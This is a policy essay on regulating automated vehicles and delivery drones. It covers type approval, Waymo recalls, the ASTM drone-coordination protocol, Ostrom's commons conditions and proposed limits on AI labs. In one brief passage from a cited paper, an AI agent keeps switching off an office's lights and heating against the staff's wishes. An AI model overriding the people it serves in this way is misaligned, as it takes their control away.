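A central authority can act at every stage of an automated vehicle's life. It can check the design before sale and set conditions on where the vehicle may drive. Later it can give the vehicle orders on the road, inspect its records, or have it repaired or withdrawn. The authority needs different knowledge to use each power well, and each power gives other road users a different assurance.

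### Approval before sale

Europe, Japan and many other markets use type approval. A manufacturer submits an example of a new model, an authority checks it against the regulations, and the manufacturer may then sell identical vehicles. Under a UN agreement of 1958, dozens of countries recognise each other's approvals. European Commission (2025) notes that EU manufacturers can therefore follow one set of rules, knowing that other countries will accept their products.

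Testing a single car works well for brakes, because an examiner can measure how quickly it stops and expect the next thousand to do about the same. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, argues that testing every relevant behaviour in this way is probably infeasible for more complex systems. An automated driving system encounters situations nobody has listed, and a software update may change how it handles them.

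On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which rely less on tests. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, keep monitoring their vehicles after sale and install a data recorder. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set only general requirements for driving, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The older lane-keeping regulation used a model driver who starts braking after a fixed number of seconds, but the draft had no equivalent.

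Officials therefore have to judge an argument and know enough to notice what it leaves out. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe. The new rules assure a pedestrian that someone outside the company has examined its reasoning, but they don't guarantee any particular braking distance.

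The forum adopted two texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country decides how to use. UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries will recognise each other's approvals, is still a draft. United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Approvals under it can therefore begin at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

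### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how an automated system drives. A company therefore needs no federal permission to remove the driver, although it does need permission to remove the brake pedal. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most US robotaxis comply with the existing standards and need no exemption.

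Self-certification gets vehicles onto the road quickly, but a wrong certificate can stand for a long time. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without manual controls. According to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025), the company claimed in July 2022 that it had certified the vehicle as meeting every federal standard. NHTSA reported several apparent violations in December 2024. In August 2025, it exempted the vehicles for demonstrations, provided that Zoox withdrew its claims of compliance. Under type approval, the authority would have had to decide whether the vehicles met the standards before they carried anyone, though that might have kept a safe design off the road for years.

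NHTSA now plans standards for how automated vehicles drive, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. US law requires standards to be objective in this way. This is one reason Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although US officials helped write it.

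China also helped write the global regulation for automated driving systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the country's industry ministry is building on it by drafting mandatory standards with more detailed requirements. These will cover Level 3 systems, which drive but may need a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no one to take over within their stated conditions. The ministry also wants better user training to prevent misuse.

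| | Who checks before sale | Rules for how the system drives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries applying Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Safety case, audits and monitoring | Draft; adoption due at the end of January 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer | No federal standard yet | Planned by January 2029 |
| China | Industry ministry | Mandatory national standards | In drafting as of June 2026 |

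### Permits with conditions

A permit applies to a particular company, place and use, and the authority can change it as evidence comes in. To do so, the authority has to know where the system works well and receive regular data on whether it still does. Other road users can then count on certain limits, such as driverless cars staying off the freeway.

In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to start a commercial service with up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026) and requires the company to keep reporting data (Baker Donelson, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*). China set narrower limits for its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

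US states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The state used these powers to suspend Cruise in 2023 and to ban Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Texas required no such permit until 2026. Companies there now need an authorisation, which the state grants largely on the basis of their own statements but can restrict or revoke.

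The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to replace these state rules with a federal framework. That would simplify compliance for companies that operate in many states. But if it took effect before NHTSA finished its standards, it could remove the permits that regulators have used to take cars off the road quickly and leave little in their place.

### Traffic tickets for a fleet

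Police can also enforce ordinary traffic law if the law names someone to cite. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but the company must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can consider it when reviewing the company's permit.

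Texas police can cite Waymo directly. The fine for a first offence of passing a stopped school bus is $500 to $1,250, so even maximum fines for all 12 citations that Waymo linked to its school-bus fault would total only $15,000, which hardly deters a large company. Human drivers have more to lose, because a Texas court can suspend their licence for up to six months after a second conviction.

Applying that rule to a fleet would be too harsh, since 3,000 cars would soon collect two convictions between them even if each drove better than any person. A fairer rule would suspend or restrict the permit when violations per encounter with a school bus exceed a set rate. The authority would then need to know how many school buses the cars had encountered, and only the company could provide that number.

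### Live commands

Air traffic controllers direct individual aircraft from minute to minute. They have to know where each aircraft is and where it is going so that pilots can rely on them to keep other aircraft out of the way. This arrangement failed at Überlingen, where two aircraft collided in midair.

There are too many road vehicles to control this way. US controllers handle a little over 5,000 aircraft at the busiest times, while the country has nearly 300 million registered road vehicles. Road authorities therefore give live orders only in special situations, such as when an officer directs cars through a junction.

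Authorities can also direct a whole fleet at once, because one message to the company can reach all its cars. Under a California law in force since July 2026, emergency officials can mark off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Officials need to know only where the emergency is and which companies operate nearby. During San Francisco's power failure, such an order could have kept more taxis from driving into the area. It would have helped less with taxis already waiting at dark junctions for a reply from remote staff.

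### Inspection

An inspector can examine a car's brakes with instruments, but most of the evidence about a driverless car's decisions is stored on the company's servers. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a single incident in Atlanta, the only report it had. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, given how much the fleet had driven.

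On 3 December, the agency sent Waymo a long list of questions, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and what part remote staff played in the decision to drive on. For each incident, it demanded video starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation and an explanation of the software's decision. It also asked about relevant software changes since March 2020 and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days.

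A company that refuses to answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. The daily penalty is small for a company like Waymo, so the agency's power to go to court probably matters more. Inspection starts too late to prevent the first visible failure, but it gives the public good reason to expect an explanation afterward.

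### A recall from first incident to fix

In a recall, a manufacturer acknowledges a safety defect and must remedy it. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update that requires no visit to a garage. Waymo's report to NHTSA gives a dated account of the school-bus recall.

| Date | Event | Days since first known incident |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First incident that Waymo later traced to the fault | 0 |
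| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix | 44–56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate | 410 |

The update ended about eight weeks after the first known incident. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Eight weeks is fast for a recall, since owners of ordinary cars can take months to bring them in for repair.

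Waymo filed the recall 23 days after the last car had received the new software, so the recall did not bring about the fix. The investigation may have put pressure on Waymo. The company's engineers identified the fault sometime in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, but it is unclear whether they did so before NHTSA stepped in. The recall did put the fault on the public record and give the agency a specific remedy to check.

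That check came in a new query, which Claims Journal reports covers 2,895 vehicles. It began almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, even though a taxi had passed another school bus in Austin within two months. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March, so the later changes may have worked. Accident investigators at the NTSB are studying the Austin incidents separately. Safety researcher Philip Koopman expected their final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

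Two other Waymo recalls show that restricting where cars drive can be much faster than changing how they drive. The dates come from Waymo's flooded-road report to NHTSA and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones.

| Fault | First reported incident | Driving restricted | Software fix finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | No suspension at school times | After 56 days |
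| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Temporarily after the April incidents; again on 19 May | After 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development when Waymo reported |

The construction-zone case also shows the danger of lifting a restriction too soon. After six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had introduced measures to help them handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the new software. In November, it had to recall the fleet once more, partly over closed freeway lanes.

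### The case for central rules

A single rule is most valuable where strangers have to interpret the same signal. Pedestrians can easily learn one lamp that shows when a car is driving itself, but not a different lamp for each manufacturer. Japan has proposed such a lamp, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which collects documents from the UN's vehicle groups. It would be compulsory at the front and rear and would shine steadily so that nobody mistakes it for an indicator. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell automated from manual driving.

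Manufacturers also want common rules because they fear that one country will block vehicles developed for another, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The UN texts may help them less than they hope, because countries can set stricter requirements than the global template, as China is doing. Two authorities may also reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

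Central rules can also protect people who have no dealings with the company. Unlike a taxi passenger choosing a ride, a child getting off a school bus cannot choose which cars are on the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and that the company declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The district could not compel it to stop. The January incident suggests that the district's caution was justified.

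An authority with power over permits could have ordered the pause, but it might not have used that power. NHTSA knew of the district's request, yet the cars kept driving.

### What regulators do not know

The manufacturer nearly always knows more about its system than the regulator does. When NHTSA questioned Waymo, for example, the agency could not work out a violation rate without the company's help. Companies could use this advantage to shape the rules. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) makes a related objection to Zoox's exemption. As the only company with a commercial exemption, Zoox has the advantages of an incumbent, and NHTSA has said its oversight can "evolve as Zoox's technology advances".

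The risk is real but limited in this case. Waymo, the market leader, never needed such an exemption. NHTSA is also revising all eight standards from which it partly exempted Zoox, so rivals with similar designs may soon not need an exemption.

Regulators can also narrow the gap by requiring data on near misses as well as crashes. Researchers at the European Commission tested simple warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large record of everyday driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, following distance ranked the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to show which fleets deserve a closer look, but crashes are so rare that most individual warnings would be false alarms.

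Extra data will be less useful to a regulator if nobody can explain the system's decisions. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole task, from recognising objects to steering. Japan has warned the UN group that this makes it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The manufacturer of such a car may have far more data than the regulator and still be unable to answer the regulator's questions.

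### Rules that arrive late

Central rules take years to write. The UN's technical regulation took roughly ten years, during which a company that updates its software monthly would release about 120 versions. NHTSA last updated its guidance on automated vehicles in 2017 and plans to take comments on the next edition until July 2027. Even finished rules can be delayed, as when NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a delay for a technology that many cars already have.

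New rules may also miss problems that have already occurred. In October 2026, ten months after San Francisco's power failure, a British paper was still suggesting that the UN group consider requirements for what a car should do if remote support does not arrive.

Defenders of the UN approach can reply that rules about how a company manages safety don't go out of date with every release. The Netherlands wants to extend this idea to AI by auditing how companies choose data, test models and control changes, so that authorities don't have to approve a model again each time it is updated. This would keep up with the software, but it would remove the independent check on each new version. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a routine release that had passed the company's own process.

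Authorities can act faster if they issue restrictions separately from long-term standards. An official can keep a car off flooded roads without knowing why it drives into floodwater. Waymo imposed such limits on itself within a day, and a regulator with the same incident reports could impose them almost as quickly.

### When one mistake spreads everywhere

If a central authority makes a mistake, it affects everyone who relies on that authority, as the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX affected airlines. Regulation 185 creates a similar risk, because a system that one careless authority approves could enter many countries.

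A central authority can spread a correction as widely as it spread the mistake, but someone has to recognise the mistake first, and the authority that made it may be reluctant to. After the second 737 MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. Countries that recognise each other's approvals should therefore keep the power to take a vehicle off their own roads without waiting for the authority that approved it.

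## Standards and coordination without a central authority

Delivery drones from rival companies fly over the same suburbs of Dallas, and no controller assigns their routes. The companies' computers send each other flight plans and change those that conflict, using a protocol that the industry largely wrote. The protocol is a consensus standard, a technical specification that experts from industry and elsewhere have agreed on in a standards body. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

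### How a committee makes a standard

The drone protocol comes from ASTM International, a private US body with more than 12,000 standards. Anyone can propose a new standard. If the relevant committee sees enough interest, a small group of volunteers writes a draft, which can take years. The draft then goes to a subcommittee and to the full committee for a vote.

For a draft ASTM standard to pass, at least 60% of eligible voters must return their ballots. Of those who vote yes or no, two thirds must approve in the subcommittee and 90% in the full committee. In a full committee with 100 votes, 54 in favour and 6 against would be just enough. Members who vote against must explain why in writing, and the committee has to consider each objection. If it finds one persuasive, the draft goes back for revision. ASTM publishes the standard after checking that the committee followed the procedure. The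 committee then has to review the standard within five years.

The members include manufacturers, customers, regulators and academics. Each company has one vote, and producers may not outnumber everyone else. A 1980 vote at another standards body shows why such limits matter. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the main US electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the largest maker of steel pipe for wiring.

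Even where voting is limited, a company can influence a standard by helping to draft it. According to DroneTalks' *The ASTM UTM USS Interoperability Standard*, Mike Glasgow co-chaired the group that developed the drone protocol while leading work on standards at Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent. Glasgow had also been chief architect of the FAA's air traffic control system for the oceans. Few outsiders had comparable experience, but his role as co-chair also gave Wing early influence over rules that its competitors would have to follow.

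### Why companies follow it

Compatibility is often the strongest reason to follow a standard. A drone company that describes its flights in its own format cannot exchange plans with anyone. Once other companies use a shared protocol, the company gains by using it too. Compatibility is a weaker reason to follow a standard like IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions behind a car's safety model, because a car can drive among others whether or not their makers follow the standard.

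Customers can write a standard into their contracts, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover if a company ignores it. In court, a company that injured someone after departing from a standard will have to explain why, and one that followed it has a stronger but not complete defence. In 1928, two American tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

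### A drone flight from plan to landing

The drone protocol is ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each operator plans its flights through a provider, which runs the software. Wing is its own provider, while other operators hire one.

The provider first turns the route into a chain of boxes. Each box is a block of airspace with a start and an end time, and the drone is supposed to stay inside. Its width depends on how accurately the drone flies. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine like this:

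total error = √(path error² + steering error² + position error²)

Suppose the path is exact, the drone strays from it by 4 metres and its navigation is off by 3 metres. The total error is 5 metres, and a box that extends 10 metres to each side will contain the drone about 95% of the time. A drone that flies twice as accurately needs a box half as wide, so its operator has a reason to invest in better equipment.

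The provider then checks a shared directory to see who else has flights nearby. The directory stores only the approximate location of each flight and whom to contact, so the provider gets the exact boxes directly from its competitors. Two flights conflict if a box from one shares at least one point in space with a box from the other and the two boxes' times overlap.

For example, suppose one company's drone has reserved the air above a junction from 12:04:00 to 12:05:00, and another company wants it from 12:04:40 to 12:05:40. The reservations overlap for 20 seconds. The regulator can give some flights priority, but between flights of equal priority, the one planned first keeps its place. The second company has to leave a little over 20 seconds later, fly higher or go around. F3548 doesn't specify which, so companies can compete to find better routes. Each drone might need only five seconds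 to cross the junction, and the two might never have come close. Larger reservations make the system safer but cause more of these unnecessary conflicts.

Before the new plan can take effect, the provider must show that it has checked the latest version of every nearby plan. Each version has its own number, so if a competitor has changed a plan in the meantime, the numbers no longer match and the provider has to check again.

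### When a drone or a company does not comply

Every plan is in one of five states, which tell other providers what to expect:

| State | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan has no forbidden conflicts | Others plan around it |
| Activated | The operator has started to use it | The drone must stay in its boxes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its boxes, or its position reports have stopped | The provider adds boxes where the drone may go and alerts others nearby |
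| Contingent | The drone cannot return to its plan | Boxes for where it may now go replace the plan, and the flight can only end |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | The provider deletes the plan |

When a drone strays from its plan, its new boxes of airspace may overlap with other flights. The operators of those flights must decide for themselves how to avoid it, so the drone that broke the rule gets the airspace. This is sensible in an emergency, since a drone with a failed motor cannot give way, but an operator could also stray repeatedly and leave others to avoid its drones. F3548 therefore requires a second check that compares an operator's flights with its plans over time and notifies the operator if too many stray.

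Providers must also pass tests. InterUSS, an open-source project, supplies software that checks a provider against each requirement in F3548. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires a report from an accepted test system before the agency will evaluate a provider that offers this kind of coordination. The FAA then issues a letter of acceptance. The agency oversees safety but leaves the companies to manage the airspace among themselves.

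The protocol works on plans, so it does little for two drones already close to each other. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current designs for drone traffic management do not define the radio channel, message format or authentication that drones would need to coordinate in flight. The last safeguard is onboard equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft.

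### What the flights and simulations measured

The first operational flights under the scheme took place in Texas on 25 June 2024. Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that the network had 13 participants a year later and no major safety incidents. In rare cases, a new provider's system failed during qualification, which stopped others from getting new flights authorised. Blocking flights is safe when a provider cannot see its neighbours' plans, but one company's fault can then ground its competitors.

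The delivery companies Wing and Flytrex flew about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace near Dallas in January and February 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service for simultaneous operations* (2026) relays the companies' report that the system resolved every conflict between flight plans. In one of the two areas, a Wing base was 1.36 miles (2.2 km) from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

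This shows that rivals can coordinate thousands of flights without a controller. It is weaker evidence about the risk of collisions. The protocol rejects plans that conflict, so a record without conflicts mainly shows that the software worked. By the method used earlier for fatal crashes, 8,000 flights without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below one in 2,700. The companies also did not report how many flights they had to delay or reroute, and that number would show how well the arrangement works as the airspace fills up.

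A simulation suggests that the protocol drone traffic providers use to coordinate flight plans may cope badly with sudden demand. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated two providers replanning 40 flights after an authority restricted part of the airspace. When all 40 requests came within 30 seconds, providers repeatedly had to restart their conflict checks because other plans had changed, and the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. A drone already in the air had 60 seconds to find a new plan before it had to declare a contingency, so these checks could use up about half of that time. The simulated providers did not try to negotiate or reroute, as better software might, but the protocol itself causes the restarts.

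Jessen also found that the order of planning can depend on the speed of a company's internet connection. One provider's flight always lost to competing requests until Jessen slowed the other provider's connection. When many companies apply at once, the seemingly fair "first planned" rule can favor the company with the fastest connection, and drone companies may end up paying for speed as trading firms do.

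ASTM's own analysis estimates that sharing plans makes mid-air collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray. The effect of participation is easy to underestimate. If a share p of drones takes part, both drones in a random pair do so with probability p². Even if sharing plans prevented every collision between participants, the remaining risk would be:

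remaining risk = 1 − p²

| Drones taking part | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 5 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |
| 99.5% | 1% | 100 times |
| 99.95% | 0.1% | 1,000 times |

A few non-participants can therefore cancel most of the benefit. According to Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), ASTM's analysis left open whether sharing plans is enough to reach the required level of safety. Their study, *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, identifies conditions in which it is not enough, because too many drones leave their planned airspace.

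### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without a government or private owner in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found they largely supported the list.

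Low-altitude airspace resembles a common pasture because it is hard to keep users out, and a block of airspace reserved for one drone is closed to all others.

| Ostrom's condition | The drone network |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met: providers must qualify, but other aircraft can enter the airspace |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly met: regulators can set local priorities, but F3548 has no fairness rules |
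| Users can help change the rules | Met for member companies |
| Monitoring by the users or people who answer to them | Mostly met: software compares flights with plans |
| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | Unclear: operators get notices, but F3548 sets no scale of penalties |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Met on paper, in the members' agreement |
| Authorities accept the users' right to organise | Met: the FAA issues letters of acceptance |
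| Larger systems have several layers | Met: companies coordinate flights under a national agreement and an international standard |

The network does worst on fairness. Companies reserve airspace for free and the first to plan gets priority, so each has a reason to book early and to book more than it needs. A box that is twice as long, twice as wide and reserved for twice as long takes up eight times as much of the shared resource. ASTM says that boxes should be no larger than safety requires, and it has providers log data that could inform later rules on fairness. Wing (2020) had already described negotiation over airspace as a later addition. A simple first step would be to limit how much each company can reserve, as Törbel limited how many cows each villager could graze.

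The comparison with Ostrom's villages has limits. The villagers lived next to each other and expected their children to use the same pasture, while in January 2026 the drone network was less than two years old and had 17 members. So far there has been enough airspace for everyone. The arrangement will face a harder test once companies have to turn away customers because a competitor has booked the route.

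### Groups whose members include AI

In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) ask what a self-governing group needs when some of its members are AI systems. In their example, an AI agent turns off an office's lights and heating to save energy, while the staff keep turning them back on. Such a group needs rules for joining, for its daily work and for changing the rules themselves. It also needs ways to pool what members know, trustworthy gatekeepers to record it, and reliable monitoring with a right of appeal. It has to settle what it may not decide and how it is governed, including how it deals with outside authorities.

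Much of this overlaps with Ostrom's list, but AI members make some conditions, such as penalties, harder to meet. According to the paper, automatic termination for breaking a rule would not affect an AI system as it would a person. A threat to expel a drone's planning software works only because the company behind it would lose business.

It is also unclear what part AI systems should play in making the rules. Pitt and colleagues argue that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons, and that letting AI systems intervene in some of these decisions may be unsafe. They also worry that people could come to choose only among options that a computer has prepared. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test any of these claims on a real group.

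The drone network avoids the problem for now by dividing the work. Software applies the rules within seconds, and people change them through a 90-day procedure, according to Butterworth-Hayes. That division would be harder to maintain if companies let AI agents bargain over airspace or draft changes to the rules.

### Who bears the cost

People outside the network have less protection. F3548 does not cover conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft unless an authority has marked off the airspace for the crewed flight. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much to rely on planning ahead versus adjusting in flight. A helicopter crew responding to an accident can hardly reserve its route in advance. Residents who hear the drones all day are also outside the network.

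A federal rule could bring in more operators and give outsiders a chance to comment. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule on drones flying beyond their pilots' sight was still under review on 3 December 2026.

Member companies keep a strong influence on the rules. A Flytrex product manager co-chairs the network's technical committee (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). Such influence is natural in a network run by its users, but the same companies also supply most of the public evidence that the network works.

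Self-regulation does worst when nobody checks compliance. The US chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside audits or real penalties, so a company could benefit from the code's reputation without following it. The drone network is better protected against this because a provider that ignores the protocol soon becomes unable to exchange plans.

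### Agreements among AI laboratories

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much harder kind of agreement, in which AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

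The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

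Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The objection is serious because such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

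Even with a better measure, laboratories would have less reason to comply than drone companies, which endanger their own drones if they ignore the protocol. A laboratory that secretly exceeds the limit gains an advantage over its rivals. Providers can also detect a straying drone from its position reports, whereas a laboratory can use a model internally for months before outsiders learn of it. An agreement would therefore need inspectors with access to unreleased models, and it still would not bind laboratories that refused to join.

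An agreement among AI companies to slow development could also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, but courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is usually not enough. Agreeing to the limits that Altman and Brockman propose would provide that evidence, which the current suit may lack.

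The companies could reply that they were acting for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that an association cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Judges are more lenient towards standards that make products work together or let customers compare them. Sharing flight plans can show drone companies where their rivals deliver, but it also allows more drones to fly. An agreement to delay better models would leave customers with worse ones. A rule that only requires certain safeguards before release would be easier to defend than a cap on how capable models can be.

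Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Laboratories could learn from such guidance what the government is likely to challenge, but Congress would have to pass a law to rule out private suits like the one the subscribers brought.

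## Combining law with industry standards and delegated checks

Few safety-critical systems run only on an authority's orders or only on agreement among their users. Airlines follow national laws and international rules, their aircraft carry equipment built to industry standards, and their pilots adjust to each other in the air. Weyer and colleagues describe such combinations with a three-level model, which they apply to European air traffic control.

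| Level | What happens there | In European air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Governments, companies and other groups agree on goals | They want more capacity, lower costs and lower emissions |
| Regulation | Specialised institutions turn the goals into rules | Eurocontrol and national bodies redesign the airspace |
| Operation | People and machines run the system from day to day | Controllers, pilots, airlines and airports manage flights |

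Participants at the same level mostly coordinate with each other, while each level tries to control the one below. Information also travels back up. In the 1990s, for example, growing delays led governments to reconsider how Europe organised its airspace.

A major step in the Single European Sky, a reform agreed in 2004, was to merge 41 national air traffic control sectors into nine larger blocks. National governments, air traffic control providers, equipment makers, trade unions and the military then had to negotiate the details, and by 2015 the talks were deadlocked. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2017 that the blocks had not made the airspace less fragmented. Everyone had accepted the goal, but many of the parties stood to lose work, income or authority from carrying it out.

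Flights still continued safely, so a broken link between levels can be expensive without being dangerous. The link from operation back to regulation matters more for safety. The near miss over Japan in 2001 showed that TCAS and controllers could give pilots conflicting instructions, but ICAO did not resolve the conflict until after the collision at Überlingen.

Aircraft operation combines several kinds of control. Pilots obey strict orders near airports, and authorities can charge noisy aircraft more or ban them. Weyer and colleagues also describe a shift towards pilots detecting conflicts with other aircraft and choosing their own routes, but this has gone less far than they suggest, since controllers still keep most airliners in Europe apart.

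Weyer and colleagues claim that governance succeeds only if all three levels and the links between them work. This claim is hard to test because an analyst can trace almost any failure to some level or link. The model is more useful as a checklist, particularly when an authority hands part of the middle level to private organisations.

### Law sets the goals and standards supply the detail

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does the same for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws. The AI Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that makes traffic-light software cannot tell from that word how many errors it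 may allow.

A harmonised standard is meant to give it an answer. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard.
2. A committee of experts drafts it. Commission officials attend as observers and have no vote.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished text meets the requirements of the law.
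4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Any company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

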